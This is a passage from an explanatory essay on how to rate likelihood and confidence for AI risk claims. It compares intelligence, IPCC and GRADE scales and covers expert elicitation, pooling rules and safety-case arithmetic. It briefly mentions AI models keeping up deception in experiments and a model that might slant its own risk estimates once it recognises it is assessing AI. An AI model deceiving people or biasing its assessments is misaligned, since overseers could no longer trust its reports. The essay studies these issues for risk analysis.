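| Large effect | Up | A treatment that at least doubles or halves the risk, for example |
| Dose-response | Up | Larger doses that go with larger effects |
| Opposing bias | Up | An effect that appears even though the likely biases would have hidden it |

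In GRADE, each problem with the evidence usually lowers the certainty rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. The reasons for raising the rating apply mainly to observational studies. GRADE has no likelihood words because the estimate itself gives the likelihood. For example, a review might report that a drug prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error from 10 to 30, and rate the certainty of that figure as moderate.

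Reviewers still have to judge how serious each problem is, so two teams can reach different ratings. But they have to name the problem behind each level they take off the rating, so a reader who disagrees can see which judgment they dispute. An American analyst's "moderate confidence" gives the reader much less detail to dispute.

### What "confidence" has meant

The word "confidence" has changed its meaning several times, in both intelligence and climate science. According to the National Intelligence University, American analysts in the 1950s used it for margins of error in estimates such as Soviet production figures. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried, then dropped, a system that used percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, much like the two columns of a confidence table. In 1984, after a contentious estimate of Soviet chemical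 weapons, a government committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that was in effect a likelihood scale, because it matched likelihood words to probability ranges.

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Agencies still disagreed after that about how confidence differed from likelihood.

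The IPCC used to define confidence as a probability. In its 2005 guidance for the fourth assessment, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. Authors also had a separate numerical scale for likelihood, and the panel's three working groups used the scales differently. The physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, the group on climate impacts combined the two, and the group on cutting emissions rated only evidence and agreement.

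In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) explains that the panel kept the five confidence terms but removed the numbers attached to them. In the fourth assessment, "medium confidence" meant that a statement was about as likely to be right as wrong, while in the fifth it meant that the evidence and agreement behind the statement were moderate.

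The two reports define confidence differently, which makes them hard to compare. A reader could check whether about 80% of the "high confidence" claims in the fourth assessment came true. The same test would make no sense for the fifth, because a well-supported claim can have any probability. The newer definition is clearer, but a finding with only a confidence level has no probability to score.

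All of these systems can be revised. As of June 2026, the UK government listed no change to its guidance since March 2025. ODNI has made technical amendments to its directive, on subjects such as annual training, and The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* argues that American analysts need a new likelihood scale. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science volume of its seventh assessment to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October. IPCC authors have worked from the 2010 note for more than a decade, so a compiler who wants to use the panel's terms should check whether it has issued new guidance for the seventh assessment.

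### Whether the two can share a sentence

American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule dates from 2013, when readers in government complained that they could not tell what the combined statements meant. It is a sensible precaution, because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may notice only the "high". But it didn't end the confusion, since agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018.

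According to the National Intelligence University, the deeper problem is that the same facts affect both the likelihood and confidence ratings. In its invented example, an analyst can sensibly say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. Changing "probably" to "almost certainly" and the confidence to low makes no sense, because an analyst with such poor evidence should not be almost certain.

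Low confidence makes sense beside most likelihoods and is suspicious only near the ends of the scale, so this objection applies only there. An analyst who expects new evidence to lower an estimate on average should lower it now, so the possible later estimates must average out to today's. Suppose today's estimate is 97%. Later estimates can't go above 100%, so the chance of a fall to 50% can be at most 6%, and the estimate is unlikely to fall far. At 90%, the chance of a fall to 50% can be up to 20%, and at 65% there can be an even chance of a fall to 30%.

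IPCC reports often rate both likelihood and confidence in one sentence. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) discusses an example from the fifth assessment about how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The assessment rated warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely" with high confidence, and warming above 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence. The lower confidence in the second rating seems natural, because scientists know less about extreme outcomes.

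But the two statements are hard to reconcile. If there is at least a 66% chance that the figure is between 1.5 and 4.5°C, there is at most a 34% chance that it is above 6°C. This follows by subtraction, so it should have high confidence too. Yet the published statement about values above 6°C has medium confidence. If the confidence level belongs to the outcome "above 6°C", it can't be both high and medium.

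The contradiction disappears if the confidence level applies to the probability statement instead. Scientists can have high confidence that the chance is below a third and only medium confidence that it is below a tenth, because the second statement is more precise and needs better evidence. Authors can also widen a range to gain confidence or narrow it and accept less, and explain their choice. For the NCSC's claim, an analyst might have moderate confidence in 25–35% and high confidence in 10–50%, and a table could print both.

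Reporting only the likelihood is simpler to read, but it leaves out how much evidence supports the estimate. In both 1990 and 2013, the IPCC estimated that doubling atmospheric CO2 would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, although scientists had done more than two decades of research in between. Only a rating of the evidence can show that the later estimate was much better supported.

Dethier raises a separate problem, which is that the likelihoods don't all measure the same thing. Some come from classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 90% of the time. Others are Bayesian, meaning researchers started with a probability for each possible value and updated it with the data. To estimate the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, the IPCC drew on three studies that used different methods and had 90% intervals of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C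 and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the narrowest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood only shows how well a claim fits the evidence on some method's scale from 0 to 1. "Likely" can still work as a probability, whatever method produced it, but someone has to decide they would bet on the number. In a confidence table, the compiler makes that decision, and shouldn't copy an interval from a study into the likelihood column without considering what the study might have missed.

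### One AI claim under all four systems

The NCSC's judgement on fully automated attacks shows how much the choice of rating system matters. The ratings below use only information that was public when the agency published the judgement in May 2025. All of them except the British likelihood rating are a compiler's estimates.

| System | Likelihood | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Unlikely (25–35%) | Moderate confidence at most |
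| US | Unlikely (20–45%) | Moderate confidence at most, in a separate sentence |
| IPCC | None | Limited evidence, medium agreement |
| GRADE | None | Very low certainty |

The British and American entries for "unlikely" look almost the same, but the American range is two and a half times as wide. An analyst using the American scale who moved from 25% to 44% after a year of new incidents would still write "unlikely", and the reader would not see the change.

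Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. That condition isn't met here, so the 30% would have to be removed, leaving no forecast to score at the end of 2027. Mastrandrea and colleagues also rule out using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. The "medium agreement" rating is a guess, because the NCSC did not publish any disagreement among its analysts.

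GRADE fits worst, because the claim isn't about the effect of anything. With no trials, a reviewer using it would start at "low". The rating would then drop to "very low", because laboratory tests of AI models are only indirect evidence about attacks on real organisations, and there were too few recorded attacks to count. "Very low" on GRADE and "moderate" on the British scale are consistent with the same facts, because GRADE's benchmark is a good set of randomised trials, while the British tool was built for analysts who have to work with secret and incomplete information.

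### Matching the scale to the claim

For forecasts, the British system is the best starting point of the four. Its ranges don't overlap, so readers can use outcomes to check whether an analyst was too cautious or too bold, and its confidence rating has published criteria. A compiler should still add a numerical probability, especially below 5%. The IPCC's scheme works well for quantities that scientists can model and measure, but most forecasts about AI wouldn't meet its criteria for assigning a likelihood. A table of such forecasts would therefore be mostly missing the likelihoods needed for scoring.

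Causal claims need a scale that accounts for what would have happened otherwise. The IPCC's two ratings are useful when the evidence is a mixture of theory, tests, observations and expert opinion, as it usually is with AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that when one finding depends on another, authors should consider rating the cause and the effect separately. The NCSC's claim that AI makes intrusions more effective and so leads to more of them would then get separate ratings for each part. The evidence for the first part might be good, but the second also depends on how many people want to attack and how well defenders respond. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea) discusses using the scheme to judge policies, where the claims are largely causal.

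GRADE is the better choice once someone has run comparative studies. Suppose researchers gave an AI model to a randomly chosen half of 60 novices, and that half broke into a practice network twice as often as the others. The evidence would start with a rating of high. A reviewer might take off one level because a practice network has no defenders watching it, and another because 60 people is a small sample, lowering the rating to low. A reader who thinks the practice network was realistic can restore the first level, and a larger trial could restore the second.

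## How is the level for an AI risk claim worked out?

An analyst can use a scale to find the word for a 30% probability, but has to work out the 30% some other way. The NCSC published no workings for its "unlikely", so an outsider can't tell which part of the judgement to dispute. When an event has happened hundreds of times, an analyst can mostly count past cases. Many of the AI risks that worry governments have happened rarely or never, so the probability has to come largely from expert judgement, and it can depend a lot on how analysts collect and combine that judgement.

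### The procedure on one claim

The compiler first rewrites the claim so that someone can later test whether it was true. The row for fully automated attacks already has such a test, which depends on whether a government cyber agency publishes a finding by the end of 2027.

The next step is to choose a base rate. Nobody had recorded such an attack by May 2025, but the base rate also depends on how many years are counted. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of an attack in the next year is 1/22 (about 5%) after twenty years without one and 1/5 (20%) after three. The shorter period suits someone who thinks the attack became possible only with recent models.

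Better records would help only partly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of 22 experts that incident records seldom show what AI contributed. They also expect the rate of attacks without AI to become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

The compiler then splits the claim into steps and asks for the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a panel puts the chance that some group launches an attack of this kind at 60%, the chance that one succeeds if launched at 50%, and the chance that an agency then detects it and publishes in time at 60%. Multiplying the first two gives 30%, which matches the NCSC's "unlikely". Including the third lowers the result to 18%, which is "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick. The NCSC's analysts were judging what attackers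 would develop, so copying their 30% into a row that also requires an agency to publish in time overstates the chance that the claim will count as true.

How finely to split a risk into steps is a matter of judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that splitting makes each question easier to answer and shows which step holds attackers back. But experts may imagine different routes through the same step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not really happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate each step, and they leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds. More steps also mean more links between them. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs among five quantities and forty-five among ten, and their workshop participants doubted that data on AI risks could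 support so much detail.

Panel members give their first estimates alone, with reasons, then discuss them and estimate again. The compiler combines the second set of numbers and only then looks up the matching word on the scale, because words can't be multiplied. If three steps are each "likely" on the British scale (55–75%), their product can be anywhere from 17% to 42%, a range that overlaps with "highly unlikely", "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". For new or very rare outcomes, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100, instead of precise figures.

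The compiler rates the evidence separately, as the last step. Even if every panel member said 30% for the automated attack, the rating would be moderate at most, because they would all have relied on the same thin evidence.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately, and a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, usually without names. The experts then revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle or a set number of rounds has passed. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But experts may drift towards the average simply because it is the average, which narrows the range of answers without adding information.

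The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. Murray and colleagues use it to make estimates about AI-assisted cyber attacks. Experts first look into the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers as a group, which often reveals that two of them understood the question differently. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator aggregates these second estimates without requiring the experts to reach a consensus.

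For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people think about the extremes. Two experts can both write "10% to 40%" when one is 60% sure of that range and the other 90% sure, so the facilitator has to adjust for the difference before comparing their ranges. The percentage is a probability, so it shouldn't go in the confidence level column.

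Many specialists in cyber security seldom work with probabilities. Murray and colleagues give them base rates, past cases and short calibration exercises, and have skilled forecasters question the specialists' reasons during the discussion. To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false figures. The whole process can take a panel up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

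### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and IDEA panels usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts on questions from their own field and gives more weight to those who do better. The organisers already know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them. For example, just before the results for a new benchmark come out, they might ask an AI panel how many of the benchmark's tasks a particular model will solve.

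For each question, an expert typically gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over twenty questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. The organisers score an expert by calculating the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's counts would differ from this pattern by at least as much. Counts of two, eight, nine and one score about 0.83. An expert with five answers in each group, half of them outside the expert's 90% ranges, scores about 0.00014.

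The organisers multiply this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't score well by giving very wide ranges, such as "between zero and a billion". Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. Under this scoring rule, an expert gets the highest expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe.

Evidence for the model comes from 33 professional studies after 2006. Of the 320 experts in them, 227 scored below 0.05, the usual cut-off for rejecting a hypothesis, but 25 of the studies had at least one expert who passed. Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined score in 26 studies. Equal weights did best in three, and averaging the experts' stated values did best in four. Easier ways of finding the good experts didn't work. Weights based on citation counts did about as well as equal weights, and in the few studies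 where experts ranked one another, those ranked higher tended to perform worse.

Those comparisons make the model look better than it is, because researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When they set the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better, though their accuracy scores fell. Nearly all the data also come from people who practise the method.

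For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable questions for testing experts. The questions need to come from the expert's field, because Cooke and his colleagues found that performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance on professional ones. But even an expert who predicts next month's benchmark results well may know little about how criminals will use AI in 2030.

Calibration training is meant to improve the experts rather than choose among them. People answer practice questions with probabilities, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and learn habits such as starting from a base rate. Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a training module lasting less than an hour in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group, measured by the Brier score (the mean squared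 gap between forecasts and outcomes).

Those questions were about world politics, and the module taught several techniques at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped or whether any would help with questions about a rare AI catastrophe. The almanac finding is another reason for doubt, since someone can learn to be well calibrated about the lengths of rivers and remain overconfident about malware. The training is worth trying because it takes only an hour, but the experts' answers still need to be checked.

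### How the pooling rule can decide the word

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptical group's estimate was about 0.1% and the worried group's about 25%.

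The plain average of 0.1% and 25% is 12.6%. Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The two groups' odds are about 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.018, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%.

| Pooling rule | Result | UK | US | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.6% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
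| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | Remote chance | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |

The choice of rule changes the word on all three scales, and it changes the expected harm by a factor of seven.

The plain average mostly follows the higher estimate. If the sceptics lowered theirs to one in 100,000, the average would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.18%. The average makes sense to a reader who thinks that only one group is right and that either is equally likely to be. The geometric mean makes more sense if each group holds part of the evidence. But one extremely confident sceptic can greatly lower a whole panel's geometric mean, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

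The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose researchers find something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Each group should then multiply its odds by ten. With the geometric mean, the pooled estimate is 15% whether the update comes before or after pooling. With the plain average, it is 39% if the update comes first and 59% if the pooling does.

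None of this shows which rule would be more accurate for a question about 2100. The compiler should choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the one that gives the preferred word. The compiler should also include the two groups' own figures in the table, because neither group believes 12.6% or 1.8%.

### When every part has to hold

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly small doubts add up. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. The paper uses "confidence" to mean the probability that the argument supports its conclusion, which would be a likelihood in a confidence table.

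One worked example is a fragment of a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim has seven components. Three are activities: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the developer shuts the system down within one. Another three are side conditions, one for each activity, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The seventh is that the activities follow one another without delay.

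If the seven components in this fragment of a safety case are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. If they are also equally probable, each needs a probability of about 99.3% for the product to reach 95%. With rougher, illustrative figures, such as 60% for detection within a day, the probability that all seven hold is only 20%. A full safety case has many more components.

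The components probably aren't independent, because one team and one budget may support all three activities. Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the seven doubts from 1. They list independence among its assumptions, but the result is a valid minimum even without it, because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The whole also can't be more probable than its least probable part, which sets a maximum.

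| Probability of each component | Lowest possible overall | If independent | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |

The result is closer to the maximum when components tend to hold or fail together. If well-run developers get all seven right and badly run ones get all seven wrong, 90% for each component means about 90% overall. Competition for money lowers the result, because spending on monitoring may leave too little for the shutdown team.

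When any one of several safeguards would be enough, dependence has the opposite effect. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 1,000 times if they are independent, but once in 10 times if a shared flaw causes every failure.

Forecasts of attacks have the same problem. Suppose twenty groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87%. But the 2% might express doubt about whether AI can do the job at all. In that case all hundred attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is 2%. A compiler who receives only "2% per attempt" can't tell which the expert meant, so the question has to specify which one is wanted.

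A low product doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because the system may be safe even if one part of the argument for its safety fails. A more thorough argument can also score lower, since every added component that carries any doubt reduces the product. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, advise using the results to compare versions of an argument and say the absolute values have little significance. Many practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive view.

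### From benchmark scores to probabilities

A panel's estimate of how much AI adds to a risk may be out of date when the next model appears. Murray and colleagues try to solve this by asking about hypothetical models at several levels of ability. They first estimate the risk without AI, using four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Then they ask how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.

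The levels of ability are benchmark tasks ranked by difficulty. The researchers typically ask a panel of experts how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had full access to a model that could solve a given coding task, but no harder one, more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers interpolate between the answers. If the panel says 20% for one task and 40% for the next, the estimate for a model halfway between them is 30%. When a new model comes out, the researchers can use its benchmark score to get a new probability without convening another panel.

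To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times, giving each expert equal weight. The results form a range, which supports claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion". The researchers warn that this range probably understates extreme losses, because the experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average case.

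The method's weak point is the link between the benchmark and the crime. Jackson and colleagues think benchmarks are most useful as signs that a capability exists, and that they are a poor measure of how likely anyone is to use it. Each quantity also depends on a single benchmark, so once models can solve all its tasks, the researchers have to extrapolate or start again with a harder one. Updates are quick, but their accuracy depends on the experts' original guesses about what a score would mean for attackers.

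### A survey of 272 experts

A broader exercise, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT FutureTech, which publishes the data, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was over 2025–2030 if governments and organisations took no extra measures against AI risks. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for example 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5. This keeps severity separate from likelihood and makes each expert's probabilities add up to 100%.

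For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave "catastrophic" an average probability of at least 10%. In a second version of the question, which assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still above 5% for every risk.

These are plain averages, so a minority of experts can produce them. If one expert in five gives a catastrophe 50 points and the others give it none, the average is 10%, the same as if everyone had said 10%. The 18 figures are also hard to combine because the risks overlap heavily. If the risks were independent, 10% for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. With the overlap, that chance could be much lower, though not below 10%.

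The definitions would make the forecasts hard to score. "Catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths or a "global loss of privacy", and experts chose the highest level that any type of harm reached. Financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion count as "severe" and those of $100 billion or more as "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion has no level. To use the survey, a compiler would need a separate row for each type of harm, but the published averages don't give the probabilities for those rows.

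### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as pathogen research well, and their time is expensive, so some teams have used language models to simulate them. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi panel made up of 50 copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, each assigned an expert role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities, received a summary of the group's answers, and estimated again, for up to five rounds.

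The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra news. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling one event from another, for example by saying 35% every time when 35% of the events happen. The panel's answers were less extreme than the humans', which may explain some of its advantage.

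The team then used the panel to estimate whether eight objections to a safety case would hold up. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which the researchers see as a strength. But copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement shows that the answer is repeatable but is only weak evidence that it is right. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, which may mean that the model gives a similar estimate to any objection that sounds reasonable.

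Murray and colleagues had a model estimate risk using five detailed profiles of cyber security specialists, and checked its estimates in several ways. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and they stayed within 3.6 percentage points when the team swapped one benchmark for a similar one. They also closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. But the two groups disagreed and nobody knows which was right, so it is hard to tell whether the model's estimates are accurate.

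Supporters of using AI models to estimate risk at Jackson and colleagues' workshop mainly argued that human experts are scarce and expensive. The main objection is that the method is circular, because the model belongs to the same family of systems whose danger it is estimating. A more capable model might recognise that it is helping to assess AI and slant its answers. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as a human's. Jackson and colleagues favour combining models with human oversight.

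Model panels are most useful for producing rough figures for hundreds of quantities, so that human experts can concentrate on the few that affect the result most. They can also generate reasons that a human panel missed. A compiler who includes a model's estimates in the pooled figure should count the model once, however many roles it was assigned, and record its name and version, because a later version may produce a different estimate.

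## Should a risk with little evidence get a single probability?

A panel can follow a good elicitation procedure and still know very little about the risk it is estimating. Some risk researchers think such a panel shouldn't give a single probability, because one number hides how much of it is guesswork. Others reply that governments have to act on these risks anyway, and that a single number is easier to act on and to score. Both sides want readers to see how weak the evidence is.

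### The case against one number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI from past cases, because none are similar enough. They think deducing it is no more reliable, because the theory it would need doesn't exist. They worry that a policy based on such a number would lack legitimacy, because the government couldn't justify the number to the people affected.

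A LessWrong post, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, reaches a similar view from within Bayesian statistics. It defines a "canonical" probability as one that stays about the same whichever reasonable scientific framework an analyst uses. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical in this sense, but the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is not, so two careful analysts can reach very different estimates from the same evidence without either making a logical mistake. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a figure for AI doom is a subjective probability, which only has to be consistent with the person's other probabilities.

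One response is to report the range of probabilities that reasonable frameworks allow, an approach called imprecise probability. People often explain the ends of the range as betting prices. Someone whose range is 5% to 40% would pay up to 5p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and would sell one for 40p or more. Between those prices they would do neither. Someone with a single probability of 20% should be willing to buy at 19p and sell at 21p, which is a strong commitment for a person who knows almost nothing.

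*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) applies this kind of criticism to AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Aven wrote that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and that uncertainty should replace it. An analyst who accepts this definition can still use probabilities to describe the uncertainty, but Aven thinks that some current approaches mislead decision-makers.

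Lohn's main distinction is between randomness and ignorance. Probability handles randomness well, but he thinks ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes. For example, he cites evidence that models keep up a deception 85% of the time. Experimenters can measure this kind of randomness, but experts don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

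### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. How sure should you be that the next roll will show a star?

He gives three answers. Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which evidence theory calls the Belief. Two faces certainly have no star and the other four could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A third of the faces you have seen have stars, so you might estimate the probability as 1/3.

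Of the three figures, only the probability requires an assumption about the hidden faces. Lohn assumes that they are like the visible ones. Under Laplace's rule, each hidden face would instead have a 2/5 chance of a star, and the probability for the roll would be 11/30, or 37%.

Lohn describes an AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. He calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

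| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The last two rows both describe an expert who says "25%". The expert with no ignorance claims to understand the risk as well as a gambler understands a fair die, which would make further research a waste of money. The other expert has one small piece of evidence for a catastrophe and three against, and knows almost nothing else about the risk, so research might greatly change that expert's estimate.

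Lohn uses this to reinterpret the 0.1% and 25% probabilities of an AI catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and worried groups gave. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn offers this only as a possibility. He thinks the reasons the groups gave imply different levels of Belief, and nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

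Lohn's formula for probability is a weak point in this scheme. If an expert has a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives the catastrophe a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give about 50%, both for that triplet and for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. When there is little evidence, the probability therefore depends mostly on how the formula treats ignorance.

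99.6% ignorance is also hard to interpret. A die has six faces, so we can count the hidden ones, but nobody knows how many "faces" an AI catastrophe has. An expert who struggles to choose between 10% and 25% will probably find it no easier to choose between 90% and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn accepts that both methods try to "quantify the unknowable", and says that clearer communication is his main aim and matters more than accuracy.

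### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Evidence theory also has rules for combining sources, and Dempster's rule is the best known. Lohn introduces the problem with a murder trial in which Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness's accusation isn't evidence either way, so the 20% doubt about Mrs Peacock counts as ignorance rather than as evidence that Mustard is innocent.

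The jury first multiplies the chances for each combination of witnesses.

| Who is reliable | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible, because they name different killers |
| Only Mrs Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |

Under Dempster's rule, the jury discards the impossible case and divides the weight of each remaining case by the total weight of those cases, 0.40. This gives a Belief of 50% that Mustard did it and 37.5% that Plum did, with 12.5% ignorance.

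Lotfi Zadeh published an example in 1984 in which Dempster's rule for combining evidence goes badly wrong. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* (Boivin, 2022) sets out the numbers. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their chances for it to get 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Every other combination is a conflict, so the rule discards the remaining 99.99% and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is a 100% chance of a brain tumour, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

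Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault was in how Zadeh had modelled the case. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, which rules it out completely. If both doctors are right about what is impossible, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Ordinary probability has the same problem, because Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem when neither source admits any ignorance.

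A little doubt about the doctors removes the paradox. If each doctor's opinion gets 99% of its original weight and the other 1% goes to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 49% each for meningitis and concussion and 1.5% for the tumour. Boivin gets a similar result by assuming only that at least one doctor is right, which gives meningitis and concussion a Plausibility of 99% each and the tumour 2%.

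Dezert, Tchamova and Han still reject Dempster's rule. They built an electronic circuit to model Zadeh's example and report that its output clearly contradicts the rule's answer. But the circuit only shows what happens when signals combine in the way its designers chose, and the dispute is about whether doctors' opinions combine in that way.

Haenni's reply seems right about this example, but it is hard to apply in practice. Allowing for 1% doubt about the doctors' reliability lowers the figure for the tumour from 100% to 1.5%, and nobody can measure a doctor's reliability that finely, let alone an AI forecaster's.

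Lohn says that combining evidence "can lead to paradoxical outcomes", citing Zadeh (1986), *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, in an endnote, and calls the problem an important shortcoming. He doesn't work through the example of the two doctors. He also presents Yager's rule, an alternative that treats conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. For the two doctors, Yager's rule would give 99.99% ignorance. That avoids the absurd diagnosis but also loses the one thing the doctors agreed on, that a tumour was improbable.

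In one example, two AI experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result of combining their estimates depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
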